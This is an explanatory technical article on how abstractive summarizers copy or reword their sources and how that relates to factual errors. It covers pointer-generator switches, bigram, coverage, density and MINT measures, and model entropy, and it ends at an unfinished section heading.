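# Copying, new wording and factual errors in abstractive summarization

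## What are copying, rewording and factual inconsistency in machine summaries?

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to produce a short text that keeps the main information of a longer one. It has two broad approaches. Extractive methods assemble a summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive methods write freely, so their wording may be new. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes extraction as easier because copying large chunks of the source gives a baseline of grammar and accuracy. Only abstractive systems can paraphrase, generalize and use outside knowledge.

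Most abstractive systems still reuse the source's words heavily. A sentence can begin as a quotation and end as a paraphrase. For each stretch of a summary, researchers therefore check whether the wording comes from the source (copying) or is new (rewording, or "generation" in the technical literature), and separately whether the content agrees with the source.

### Writing one word at a time

An extractive system can simply classify each sentence of the document as in or out of the summary, but an abstractive system has to generate text. In the usual design, an encoder turns the source into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder uses them to produce the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, given the source and the summary so far. The program picks a probable entry, appends it and repeats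 the step until the model produces an end marker. Many systems extend several candidate summaries in parallel (beam search), but no step in the process compares the result with the source.

Early models had trouble with words outside their fixed vocabulary. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Summarization with Read-Again and Copy Mechanism*, explain that these include rare words such as proper names, and that a larger vocabulary slows the decoder, which must compute a probability for every entry at every step. News articles are full of names. See and colleagues give the example of a report on Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency. Their baseline model's summary began with "UNK UNK", two placeholders for unknown words, instead of his name. The word "thwart" was in the model's vocabulary but had seldom appeared in its training data. The article reported Buhari's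 confidence that his administration could thwart criminals, but the summary said the administration was confident it could destabilize Nigeria's economy.

### Copying as a visible operation

The remedy was to give the decoder a second way of producing a word. The pointer-generator network of See and colleagues is the best-known version. At each step an ordinary summarization network already computes attention weights, one for each position in the source, which add up to 1 and set how much each source word contributes to the next prediction. The pointer-generator uses the same weights again, as a probability distribution over the source words themselves, and mixes it with the vocabulary distribution. In the notation of Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, the probability of the next word w is

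P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w)

P_vocab(w) is the probability of w in the vocabulary distribution, and it is zero for a word outside the vocabulary. P_copy(w) is the sum of the attention weights at every position where w occurs in the source, and it is zero for a word not in the source. The switch p_gen is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from its current state, the relevant source context and the preceding word. The network learns the switch from ordinary training on pairs of articles and summaries, without labels for when to copy. The switch adds 1,153 parameters to about 21.5 million.

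See and colleagues illustrate the network with a football report and the summary "Germany beat Argentina 2-0". The report contains "2-0", but the vocabulary does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the decoder has written "Germany beat Argentina" and p_gen is now 0.2. If "2-0" occurs twice in the report, with attention weights of 0.4 and 0.3, then P_copy("2-0") is 0.7 and its total probability is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, all of it from copying. A common word such as "on", with a vocabulary probability of 0.3 and an attention weight of 0.05, gets 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. Two steps earlier, "beat" could come only from the vocabulary, because the report has "victorious" and "win" but not "beat". With p_gen at 0.9 and a vocabulary probability of 0.4, its total probability was 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

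Copying in such a network can be inspected by printing p_gen beside each word. The mean p_gen was 0.53 at the end of training but 0.17 when the finished model wrote summaries on its own. See and colleagues attribute the gap to training, when the network receives the correct preceding word at every step. Wilber and colleagues later recorded p_gen across a whole test set. Currency signs and proper names were the most likely to be copied. Sentence-final punctuation was usually generated, with a mean p_gen of 0.915, and made up 92% of the tokens above 0.95. The model mostly copied sentences and used generation to choose where to cut them off.

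Even this evidence needs some care, because about half (52%) of the five-token sequences that ended in such punctuation also occurred in the article. A model can draw a token from the vocabulary distribution instead of copying it and still produce text identical to the source.

### How the switch disappeared

By 2019 the leading summarizers had dropped the copy mechanism. Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, left it out of a summarizer they built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They wanted a model with minimal requirements, and a copy mechanism would have added settings to tune. Earlier summarizers had used copying to handle unknown words, but these rarely caused Liu and Lapata problems because their vocabulary consisted of subwords, fragments from which a decoder can spell out an unfamiliar name.

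Their results suggest that pretraining made up for the loss of the copy mechanism. The usual metric, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a reference summary, the human-written summary that a dataset pairs with each document. On articles from the *New York Times*, the pointer-generator with its add-on to reduce repetition scored 43.7 on single-word overlap. A Transformer (the now-standard network design, which relies on attention throughout) with neither pretraining nor a copy mechanism scored 35.8, and the pretrained model without a copy mechanism scored 49.0. These systems differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of copying, but after it there was little reason to keep a copy mechanism.

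Much of the later research builds on two models from the same period. BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) learned by reconstructing corrupted documents, and PEGASUS (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) learned by generating important sentences removed from a document. Both are standard Transformers. Every decoder layer attends to the encoded source at each step, but the model outputs a single distribution over one vocabulary. In terms of the equation, p_gen is always 1. When BART writes "Argentina" in a summary of a report about Argentina, no variable in the model shows whether the word came from the report or from the model's general knowledge of football.

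Today's large language models (LLMs) work the same way, except that the source is in the prompt. According to Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), pointers fell out of favour once attention-based models took over, because attention can already retrieve any earlier token and a separate pointer looked redundant. LLMs still copy, through internal components such as induction heads. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, then when A appears again, an induction head attends to that B and raises its probability as the next token. Copying is spread across many heads, with a short test sequence activating 13 to 15 of them in the paper's standard 1.7-billion-parameter models. When the researchers added a copy gate, using the same kind of mixture as the pointer-generator, the count fell to 4 and the models copied better. The gate was tested in research models and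 is not part of standard LLMs.

LLMs learn to copy, so their copying can fail. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings of zeros and ones, or to turn a list of numbers into a Python list. All three models failed on a substantial share of inputs, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. Wen and colleagues propose a mechanism similar to the induction head, in which the model looks for an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written and continues from there. A string full of repeats therefore leads it to continue from the wrong place. They chose repetitive strings on purpose, and a news article is much easier to copy, so their result is more relevant to the copying mechanism than to summaries.

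When a model has no switch that shows when it is copying, researchers have to infer copying from the text. *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020) checks whether each pair of adjacent words in a summary by BART or PEGASUS also occurs in the source. *Not too long do read* (2025) similarly counts new word sequences in summaries that LLMs such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 generate from scientific abstracts.

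### Two collections of news

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, one of which encourages models to copy and the other to reword. CNN/DailyMail contains roughly 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*. Both publishers add a few bullet-point highlights to their articles. These serve as the reference summary and tend to stay close to sentences in the article.

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) presents XSum, a dataset built to discourage extraction. It contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each begins with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. In one example, the article describes an accident on Sao Joao beach, south-west of Lisbon, in which a middle-aged man and a young girl died.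 The summary instead uses the phrases "a man and a child" and "a beach in Portugal".

Narayan and colleagues measured how far the reference summaries in each collection depart from their articles:

| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article, in words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Word pairs in the summary that are not in the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
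| ROUGE-1 of the article's opening as a summary | 29 | 41 | 16 |

The last row shows the single-word overlap between the reference and a "summary" that copies the first three sentences of the article for CNN, the first four for the *Daily Mail*, and the first one for XSum. This crude method is hard to beat on the *Daily Mail* but nearly useless on XSum, where a model has to reword.

Narayan and colleagues built XSum by using the opening sentence of each news article as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. The opening sentence often includes facts that the rest of the article takes for granted and may not state, such as a first name or a year. Human annotators found unsupported material in about three quarters of a sample of these sentences. A model trained on XSum therefore learns from reference summaries that often contain information their sources don't support.

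### Faithful and factual, intrinsic and extrinsic

The standard vocabulary for errors comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020). A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. Many papers call this "factually consistent". A faithful summary can paraphrase the document and include anything a reader can infer from it. A summary is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains the information.

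A summary can be faithful to its source without being factual, and the reverse is also possible. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that wrongly dates the founding of Google to 2001. An answer that repeats this date is faithful but false, while one that gives the correct year, 1998, is factual but unfaithful.

Maynez and colleagues classify unfaithful content by where its material comes from. Their running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor.

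An intrinsic error is a statement that combines or alters material from the source in a way the source does not support. For example, one model began its summary with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office of London mayor both appear in the article, but nothing in it indicates that he is a former mayor.

Extrinsic content is material that the source neither states nor implies. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", but the first name is wrong and never appears in the article. Extrinsic content can also be true, as when a third model placed the election in 2016. The article doesn't give the year, but it is correct and also appears in the journalist's own summary.

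Researchers disagree about whether a correct addition of this kind is an error. Maynez and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement, but accept such additions when they improve the summary, since human summarizers also draw on what they know. Whether these additions count as errors affects the error count, most of all on XSum.

Later papers use these terms differently. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) reserves "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. This is narrower than the original sense, which also covers the claim that Khan was once mayor, a claim the article on Goldsmith neither contradicts nor supports. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for output that is not grounded in the model's training data, which is a different concept. Some papers also use "factuality" to mean faithfulness. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align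 with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results between benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions.

The question behind much of this research is whether errors arise where a summary uses new wording. If they do, a program could direct a human checker to the risky words by comparing the summary with the article, without access to the model. The false word "destabilize" fits this idea because it was also new. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is a poor fit, since the name and the office both come from the article and the error lies in joining them. "A man and a child" doesn't fit either, because it is new wording with no error.

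## How can a model with no copy operation be said to copy, and how much do models copy?

BART, PEGASUS and LLMs have no switch like p_gen, so Xu and colleagues defined copying by its result. They checked whether each pair of consecutive words in a summary occurs anywhere in the source. Pairs that do are existing bigrams and count as copying, while the rest are novel bigrams and count as generation.

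Xu and colleagues present these labels as an approximation. Because the labels depend only on the source and the summary, a program can apply them to a summary by a person or a commercial LLM as easily as to one by BART, but they don't show how the model arrived at a phrase. They are still related to the model's predictions, since BART and PEGASUS are usually more certain of the next word when it completes an existing bigram.

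### Why the rule uses pairs of words

The pairs consist of whole words, although BART and PEGASUS generate subwords, so one pair can take more than two decoding steps. Matching subwords would distort the count. If a model builds "Buhari" from three subwords and the name is in the article, the name alone adds two matching pairs. Whole words also give both models the same units, whereas their subword vocabularies, with 50,265 entries for BART and 96,103 for PEGASUS, can split the same name differently.

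Using two words is a compromise. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, faced the same choice when they designed a method that makes an LLM more likely to continue with word pairs from the source. They argue that using single words would favour every word of the source regardless of context, while longer sequences rarely match anything.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) counts the word sequences in summaries that do not occur in the article, and both problems appear in its results. The table gives these results for the human-written references, the pointer-generator and BERTSUM, which is Liu and Lapata's summarizer without a copy mechanism.

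| Share not in the article | Single words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, references | 12% | 51% | 71% |
| CNN/DailyMail, pointer-generator | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| CNN/DailyMail, BERTSUM | 5% | 15% | 23% |
| XSum, references | 39% | 85% | 96% |
| XSum, pointer-generator | 30% | 74% | 91% |
| XSum, BERTSUM | 29% | 76% | 91% |

If copying were measured by matching single words, 88% of the text in the CNN/DailyMail references would count as copied, although only about 1% of their sentences repeat an article sentence exactly. If it is measured by three-word sequences, more than 90% of the text in both the models' and the journalists' XSum summaries counts as new, and the two differ by only five points. Word pairs show a clear gap between models and journalists on both collections.

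Longer sequences are better for finding long verbatim passages. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measures how much of the prompt LLMs repeat while reasoning about arithmetic problems buried in long texts. It uses word triples for the overall amount of copying and ten-word sequences to find passages that the model must have transcribed. All seven models copied more as the prompt got longer.

### A false sentence made almost entirely of existing pairs

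Durmus and colleagues begin with an error by BottomUp, a 2018 summarizer that first selects words from the article and then writes a summary with a copy mechanism. The article reports that the world's oldest person "has died a few weeks after celebrating her 117th birthday", and its next sentence begins "Born on March 5, 1898". The summary reads "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898."

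This sentence is false, but the bigram rule counts it as 91% copied. It has 12 words and 11 pairs of adjacent words, counting "'s" and the comma as words and leaving out the final full stop. The first seven words, up to "died", appear in the article as an unbroken run and supply six of the copied pairs. The other five, from "on" to "1898", are a second run and supply four more, so only "died on" is new.

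The error is in the date, but every word pair within the date counts as copied. The rule correctly locates where the model joined the two runs, because the pair there is novel. A checker who looked there would find only two ordinary words that both occur in the article.

Punctuation also affects the result. If the program includes the final full stop, it counts "1898" and the full stop as another new pair, but only because the article has a comma after the year.

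### Where the rule mislabels words

Some word pairs in a summary match the article by chance. "Of the" and "in the" occur in almost any news article, so even an entirely new sentence will share pairs with it. The XSum references give a rough upper limit for chance matches on short news articles. Journalists wrote them as introductions, not extracts, yet 15% of their word pairs occur in the article. Some of these are names and set phrases that an accurate summary can hardly avoid, so chance accounts for less than 15%.

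Triples match by chance less often. In *Not too long do read*, the prompt contained five example summaries of other scientific papers. Between 87% and 96% of the new summaries shared no triple with any of the examples, depending on the LLM.

A longer source also contains more pairs to match, so the same sentence can count as more heavily copied from a long report than from a short abstract. This makes figures hard to compare between documents of very different lengths.

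Synonyms cause the opposite error. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the source says a supreme court "reserved its verdict on a batch of pleas which have raised questions". The summary replaces "verdict" with "decision" and "which" with "that", and is otherwise identical. A reader would call this a copied sentence with two small edits. But each changed word breaks two word pairs, the one it ends and the one it begins, so 4 of the 14 pairs are novel. The word "on" counts as generated because it follows "decision", although it is unchanged from the source.

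Changing a word's ending has the same effect. If an article has "Barker returned to the stage" and the summary has "Barker returns to the stage", two of the summary's four word pairs count as novel. Reducing words to their stems before matching would avoid this.

The rule is also sensitive to order. If an article contains "Chelsea beat Arsenal" and its summary contains "Arsenal beat Chelsea", both word pairs in the summary are novel, although every word comes from the article. The accurate "Arsenal lost to Chelsea" also consists of novel pairs. Labelling a pair novel shows only that the wording has changed, so a reader still has to check whether the meaning has changed too.

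Chance matches exaggerate copying, while small edits hide it. These errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on CNN/DailyMail, where half of the word pairs in the references are new but only 3% of those from the pointer-generator are. The gap of about ten points between the models and the references on XSum is less certain.

### Measures that take in longer stretches

The simplest summary statistic based on the rule is the share of novel n-grams:

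novel n-gram share = (n-grams in the summary that do not occur in the source) ÷ (all n-grams in the summary)

Counting copied word pairs doesn't show how they are arranged. Ten copied pairs could form one long quotation or ten separate scraps. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) proposed two measures based on fragments when they introduced *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million articles with summaries from 38 news publishers.

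To find the fragments, a program starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the article. It marks that run as a fragment and continues with the word after it. A word that occurs nowhere in the article counts as new, and the program moves on by one. If |f| is the length of a fragment and |S| the length of the summary, both in words, then

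coverage = (sum of |f| over all fragments) ÷ |S|

density = (sum of |f|² over all fragments) ÷ |S|

Coverage is the share of summary words that lie in a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment each summary word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary has fragments of three and four words, so its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (3² + 4²)/10 = 2.5.

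They added density because a summary can have high coverage and still rearrange the article's words into ideas that the article does not contain. The sentence about the oldest person has a coverage of 12/12 = 1 and a density of (49 + 25)/12, or about 6.2. A 12-word sentence would have a density of 12 if it were copied whole and 1 if it were assembled from single words scattered through the article, but its coverage would be 1 either way. Density is also less sensitive to chance matches, because a lone "the" adds 1 to the sum while a seven-word run adds 49. But density has no upper limit, since a longer copied passage can always raise it.

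Durmus and colleagues sort whole sentences instead of scoring words. They give each summary sentence the first of these labels that fits:

- **Sentence extraction:** the sentence is identical to a source sentence.
- **Span extraction:** the sentence is an unbroken part of a source sentence.
- **Word extraction:** the sentence is what remains of a source sentence after some of its words are deleted.
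- **Perfect fusion:** the sentence joins unbroken parts of two or more source sentences in their original order.

"Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" can be either word extraction or perfect fusion. It is word extraction if one source sentence says where Joejoe lives and how many followers he has, and the summarizer cut where he lives. It is perfect fusion if the source introduces Joejoe in one sentence and gives the number in the next, beginning with "He". The sentence about the oldest person is a perfect fusion of two source sentences, though "perfect" refers to the wording, not the accuracy.

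Dreyer and colleagues wanted a single score that would also register text copied with small edits. Their measure, MINT, is

MINT = 1 − 5 ÷ (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ + 1/lcsr)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the summary's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the source. The term lcsr is the length of the longest common subsequence (the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed) divided by the length of the summary. The fraction is the harmonic mean of these five numbers, an average that stays close to the smallest of them. MINT is 0% for sentences copied whole in their original order and rises towards 100% as the wording departs from the source.

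A highly abstractive summary may share no four-word sequence with the source, which would make the harmonic mean zero or undefined. Dreyer and colleagues therefore smooth the counts, replacing each one with the average of that count, the smoothed count for the next shorter length and the raw count for the next longer length.

Without this smoothing, the sentence about the oldest person has values of 12/12, 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 12/12, which give a MINT score of about 15%. The sentence about the court has values of 13/15, 10/14, 7/13, 4/12 and 13/15, which give about 42%. (Dreyer and colleagues print the last value as 12/15, but 13 of the 15 words are unchanged.) Without the subsequence value, the court sentence would score 46%, so including it only slightly reduces the effect of the two synonyms.

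| | Oldest person (false) | Supreme court (accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Novel pairs | 9% | 29% |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Density | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| MINT, unsmoothed | 15% | 42% |

The false sentence is more heavily copied than the other on every measure. The measures only compare strings of words, so they can't show whether the date given with "died" is the date of death.

The subsequence component, lcsr, also has a weakness. Many of the words in a short sentence will appear in the same order somewhere in an article of several hundred words, even if the sentence was not copied. When BART summarizes XSum articles, only 9% of its four-word sequences occur in the article, but lcsr is 55%. The harmonic mean reduces the effect on the MINT score, which is 80% for these summaries.

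The most recent proposal comes from Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*. They object that the share of novel n-grams ignores the length of the source. For a summary of S words and a source of O words, they define

SA = 2SO/(S + O) × (1 − c)³

where c is the share of the summary that overlaps with the source, in single words, pairs or the longest common subsequence. The reference summary gets a score, RA, by the same formula. An abstraction ratio, AR, then divides the cubed term for the model's summary by the cubed term for the reference, so that a ratio above 1 means the model reworded more than the human writer did.

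The length factor does little of what it should, because it changes little with the length of the source. For a 20-word summary, it is 33 when the source has 100 words and 40 when the source has 10,000. But it nearly doubles when the summary doubles in length, so if two summaries have the same share of new words, the longer one scores higher.

Katwe and colleagues also use the ratio to flag likely hallucinations, treating values above 2 as high risk. They tested it on 50 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail without any human judgments of faithfulness, so the thresholds remain a guess. At one point they describe a high ratio as a sign that the model reworded too little, which contradicts their definition. With single words as the unit, the false sentence about the oldest person would have an SA and an AR of zero, and so would be rated as having the lowest possible risk.

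### How much fine-tuned summarizers copy

Durmus and colleagues found that models trained on CNN/DailyMail copied far more than the people who wrote the training summaries. FastRL, in the table below, selects sentences from the article and then rewrites them.

| CNN/DailyMail | Exact sentence | Part of a sentence | Words deleted | Two sentences joined | Novel pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 1% | 2% | 9% | 13% | 51% |
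| Pointer-generator | 35% | 34% | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| FastRL | 9% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| BottomUp | 8% | 18% | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| BERTSUM | – | 14% | 53% | 16% | 15% |

About 85% of the pointer-generator's sentences come from a single article sentence, either whole or with parts cut away, compared with 13% of the reference sentences. The pointer-generator mostly repeats article sentences or unbroken parts of them, BERTSUM mostly deletes words from them, and BottomUp, which produced the false date of death, joins sentences most often.

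*On the Abstractiveness of Neural Document Summarization* (Zhang, Yao and Yan, 2018) had already made a similar comparison on the same collection, and its pointer-generator figures agree well with the table. When the model used its add-on against repetition, 96% of its word pairs and 70% of its sentences occurred in the article. That 70% matches the sum of exact sentences and sentence parts in the count by Durmus and colleagues.

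They measured copying in a basic encoder-decoder network with attention but no pointer, which could not take words directly from the article. Even so, 76% of the word pairs and 11% of the sentences in its summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 49% and 3.5% for the reference summaries. Copying was therefore common in networks without a copy operation before pretrained models arrived.

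Zhang and colleagues removed the vocabulary from a pointer-generator, so that every word of the summary had to come from the article. This system scored 39.7 on single-word ROUGE, against 39.5 for the full network and 40.0 for the first three sentences of each article. It ran twice as fast as the full network and used about a quarter of the graphics memory. Three raters who compared summaries of 30 documents gave the copy-only and full systems similar marks for relevance and informativeness. On CNN/DailyMail, these tests therefore showed almost no benefit from the ability to write new words.

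A graph-based system in the same comparison was much closer to the human writers in how much it copied. Its whole-sentence overlap was 3.3%, and 60% of its pairs came from the article. But its summaries often departed from what the article reported, and the raters gave it 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, against 4.5 for the references. Low overlap can therefore come from good paraphrase or from text that is unfaithful to its source.

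The pretrained models that followed also kept close to the article. Bannihatti Kumar and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Are Abstractive Summarization Models truly 'Abstractive'?*, compared BART, PEGASUS and T5, another pretrained encoder-decoder model, on both collections. They report BLEU-2, usually defined as the geometric mean of the shares of matching words and word pairs. If they used that definition, their scores imply that about 85% of BART's word pairs on CNN/DailyMail occur in the article, compared with 76% for PEGASUS, 77% for T5 and 44% for the references. On XSum the shares are 21% to 27% for the models and 14% for the references. These values are close to what Durmus and colleagues counted for older systems.

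In one of their examples of such copying, an article about the British royal family mentions Prince George's first year, "which boosted the economy by £247m". BART's summary drops "which" to make the sentence "prince george's first year boosted the economy by £247m". Its next three sentences are also clauses from the article with a few small words removed or replaced. The journalist's summary refers to "copycat designs" that will bring "a welcome boost to the high street".

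### Why the training data matters more than the architecture

How much an architecture copies depends heavily on its training data. When the pointer-generator is trained on CNN/DailyMail, 3% of the word pairs in its summaries are novel, compared with 74% when it is trained on XSum. For BERTSUM, which has no copy mechanism, the figure rises from 15% to 76%. The models that Durmus and colleagues tested are within about 12 points of each other on each dataset, but switching datasets changes a model's figure by 60 points or more. None of the models trained on XSum produced a sentence by shortening a single article sentence.

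That comparison changes the training data and the test articles together, so the difference could come from the articles. Katwe and colleagues separated the two by also testing each model on the collection it wasn't trained on. A BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail took about 97% of its words from the article on both collections. A PEGASUS model fine-tuned on XSum took 68% on XSum and 75% on CNN/DailyMail. Each model copied at roughly the same rate on both collections. BART and PEGASUS differ in other respects, but Dreyer and colleagues found the same contrast within BART alone. Its MINT score was 17% after training on CNN/DailyMail and 80% after training on XSum.

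Training explains much of this, because it raises the probability of the next word of the reference summary, given the article and the summary so far. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference often follows a sentence of the article, so the best guess for the next word is often the next word of that sentence. In XSum, that guess is usually wrong, and the model learns to predict other words. Adding or removing a copy mechanism changes how easily a network can copy a source word, but the reference summaries determine how often copying gives the right next word during training.

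The models still copy more than their references do on both collections, probably because of decoding. A phrase can be reworded in many ways, and the model spreads its probability over them, while copying the article gives only one continuation. Searching for the most probable text therefore often produces the article's wording, even where people reworded about half of the time.

### How closely LLMs follow their sources

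General-purpose LLMs summarize on request, without fine-tuning on either news collection, and they copy much less than the fine-tuned models. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, measured summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by nine LLMs of the GPT-4o generation. Coverage was 0.83 and density 2.7, compared with 0.81 and 2.1 for newly commissioned human summaries. The LLMs and the human writers took almost the same share of their words from the article, but the LLMs took them in slightly longer runs. BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail has a density of about 15, according to Dreyer and colleagues.

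Wang and colleagues also trained small models on summaries written by LLMs. These models copied much more than those LLMs did, with coverage between 0.93 and 0.98 and density between 6 and 18. Their average density was 14.5 when the training summaries came from a narrow set of LLM outputs and 9.3 when they came from nine different LLMs. The researchers' explanation is that different LLMs express the same content in different words, which makes the small model less likely to rely on the article's phrasing.

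Scientific summaries show a similar gap between people and LLMs. *Not too long do read* compared summaries by five open-weight LLMs with short notes that researchers had written on papers in the bibliographies of review articles. The share of novel word pairs was 74% to 82% for the LLMs and 86% for the researchers, and the share of novel single words was 33% to 40% for the LLMs and 46% for the researchers. The LLMs were given the length of the human note as a guide, but most wrote much longer summaries, averaging 29 to 153 words, against 25 for the researchers.

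These shares are far higher than the 51% for CNN/DailyMail references, but the scientists did not necessarily reword more than the journalists. The scientists' source was an abstract of about 190 words, so there was less text to match. Stock openings also count as new wording. One human note begins "This paper shows how", a phrase an abstract is unlikely to contain.

The amount of copying also depends on the type of LLM. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) compared reasoning LLMs, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with LLMs that answer directly. On two collections of everyday dialogues, the reasoning models' summaries had more words that were not in the dialogue and lower coverage. The other models' summaries were closer to the human references in both length and coverage. Models can therefore use more new wording than human writers, as well as less.

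For the strongest models of early 2026, the evidence is less direct. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 with human writers on five collections, from news to European legislation in 24 languages, but did not count shared word sequences. The models followed the order of the source more closely than people did on every collection, and they compressed the source less. The human summaries also had a more varied vocabulary, including on a measure that corrects for length. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may paraphrase and use synonyms more, while the models repeat the technical terms of the subject. That fits the smaller gaps in the direct counts of earlier LLMs, but a model can keep the source's order and terms while rewording every sentence, so order and vocabulary cannot replace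 a count of shared sequences.

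## Is a model more certain when it copies?

Xu and colleagues sorted word pairs into existing and novel to compare how certain the model was about each kind. A model is certain in this sense when it puts nearly all the probability for the next token on one or a few candidates. Certainty describes only the spread of the probabilities, so a model can be certain of a wrong word.

Entropy expresses that spread as one number. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

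H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In general, an entropy of H means the same uncertainty as a choice among e^H equally likely tokens.

Vocabulary size complicates comparisons between models. Suppose, with invented figures, that BART has written "Germany beat" and assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "Argentina", 0.25 to "Brazil" and 0.12 to "the". It spreads the remaining 0.03 evenly over the other 50,262 entries. The three plausible tokens contribute 0.91 to the entropy, and the rest add 0.43. PEGASUS has nearly twice as many entries, so the same 3% would add slightly more.

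Xu and colleagues therefore trim the distribution before they compute its entropy. They keep the most probable tokens, taking only as many as they need to reach a total of 95%, and rescale those probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the top three tokens total 97%. Rescaling gives 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.91, equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. When one token has a probability of 95% or more, the trimmed entropy is exactly 0.

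### Lower entropy for existing pairs

Xu and colleagues used the large versions of PEGASUS and BART, each fine-tuned separately on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For each of the four models, they recorded the entropy at 10,000 generation steps and sorted the steps by whether the word pair just produced occurs in the article.

| Median entropy | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs | 0.95 | 1.20 |
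| Novel pairs | 2.27 | 1.75 |
| Difference | 1.32 | 0.55 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the model's uncertainty at a typical existing pair is equivalent to choosing among two or three equally likely tokens, compared with nearly ten at a typical novel pair. The gap is less than half as large on XSum, where the figures are about three and six.

Xu and colleagues call the link between copying and low entropy strong. They also note that most low-entropy steps on CNN/DailyMail produce existing pairs. This is weaker evidence than the medians, because most steps overall on that collection produce existing pairs.

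Errors in the bigram rule may partly explain why the difference is smaller on XSum. When a model rewords nearly everything, a larger share of its existing pairs are chance matches, and some of its novel pairs end in an unchanged word that is easy to predict. Both kinds of mislabelling bring the two medians closer together.

PEGASUS and BART have nearly the same ROUGE score on CNN/DailyMail (44.17 and 44.16 for single words), but they differ in certainty. PEGASUS made more of its copying choices with low entropy, and it was more certain at the start of each sentence. It also produced more low-entropy word pairs that are not in the article, especially on XSum, so low entropy is not a reliable sign of copying.

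### Where the uncertainty falls in a sentence

Both models were least certain at the beginning of a sentence and most certain at the end. On CNN/DailyMail, entropy dropped below 2 after the first 20% of the sentence, while on XSum it stayed fairly level and began to drop considerably only after 80%.

Xu and colleagues suggest, from reading the summaries, that a model trained on CNN/DailyMail makes a few uncertain choices that determine which article sentence to use. Once it has reproduced the beginning of that sentence, it copies the rest with little uncertainty. An XSum summary is a single sentence that draws on several parts of the article, so the model is still selecting content as it writes.

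Grammar also affects entropy. Xu and colleagues parsed the PEGASUS summaries into nested phrases and marked each phrase with brackets. The syntactic distance between two neighbouring words is the number of brackets between them. In "[the old man] [slept]", the distance is 0 between "old" and "man" and 2 between "man" and "slept", where one phrase closes and another opens. Entropy typically fell from one word to the next when the distance was 0, and tended to rise as the distance grew.

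At a phrase boundary, a sentence can continue in many ways. After "New", "York" is easy to predict, but after "New York" the model could add a prepositional phrase, start a verb or stop. In one PEGASUS summary, the clause "who has not been identified" had an average entropy of 2.2, compared with 0.5 for the noun "driver" before it and 0.1 for the comma that closed it. The words of "16 felony counts" had entropies of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.01. The most certain phrases were often short facts like this one, with numbers or dates that the model had probably copied.

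### Finding the last word and reading off the next

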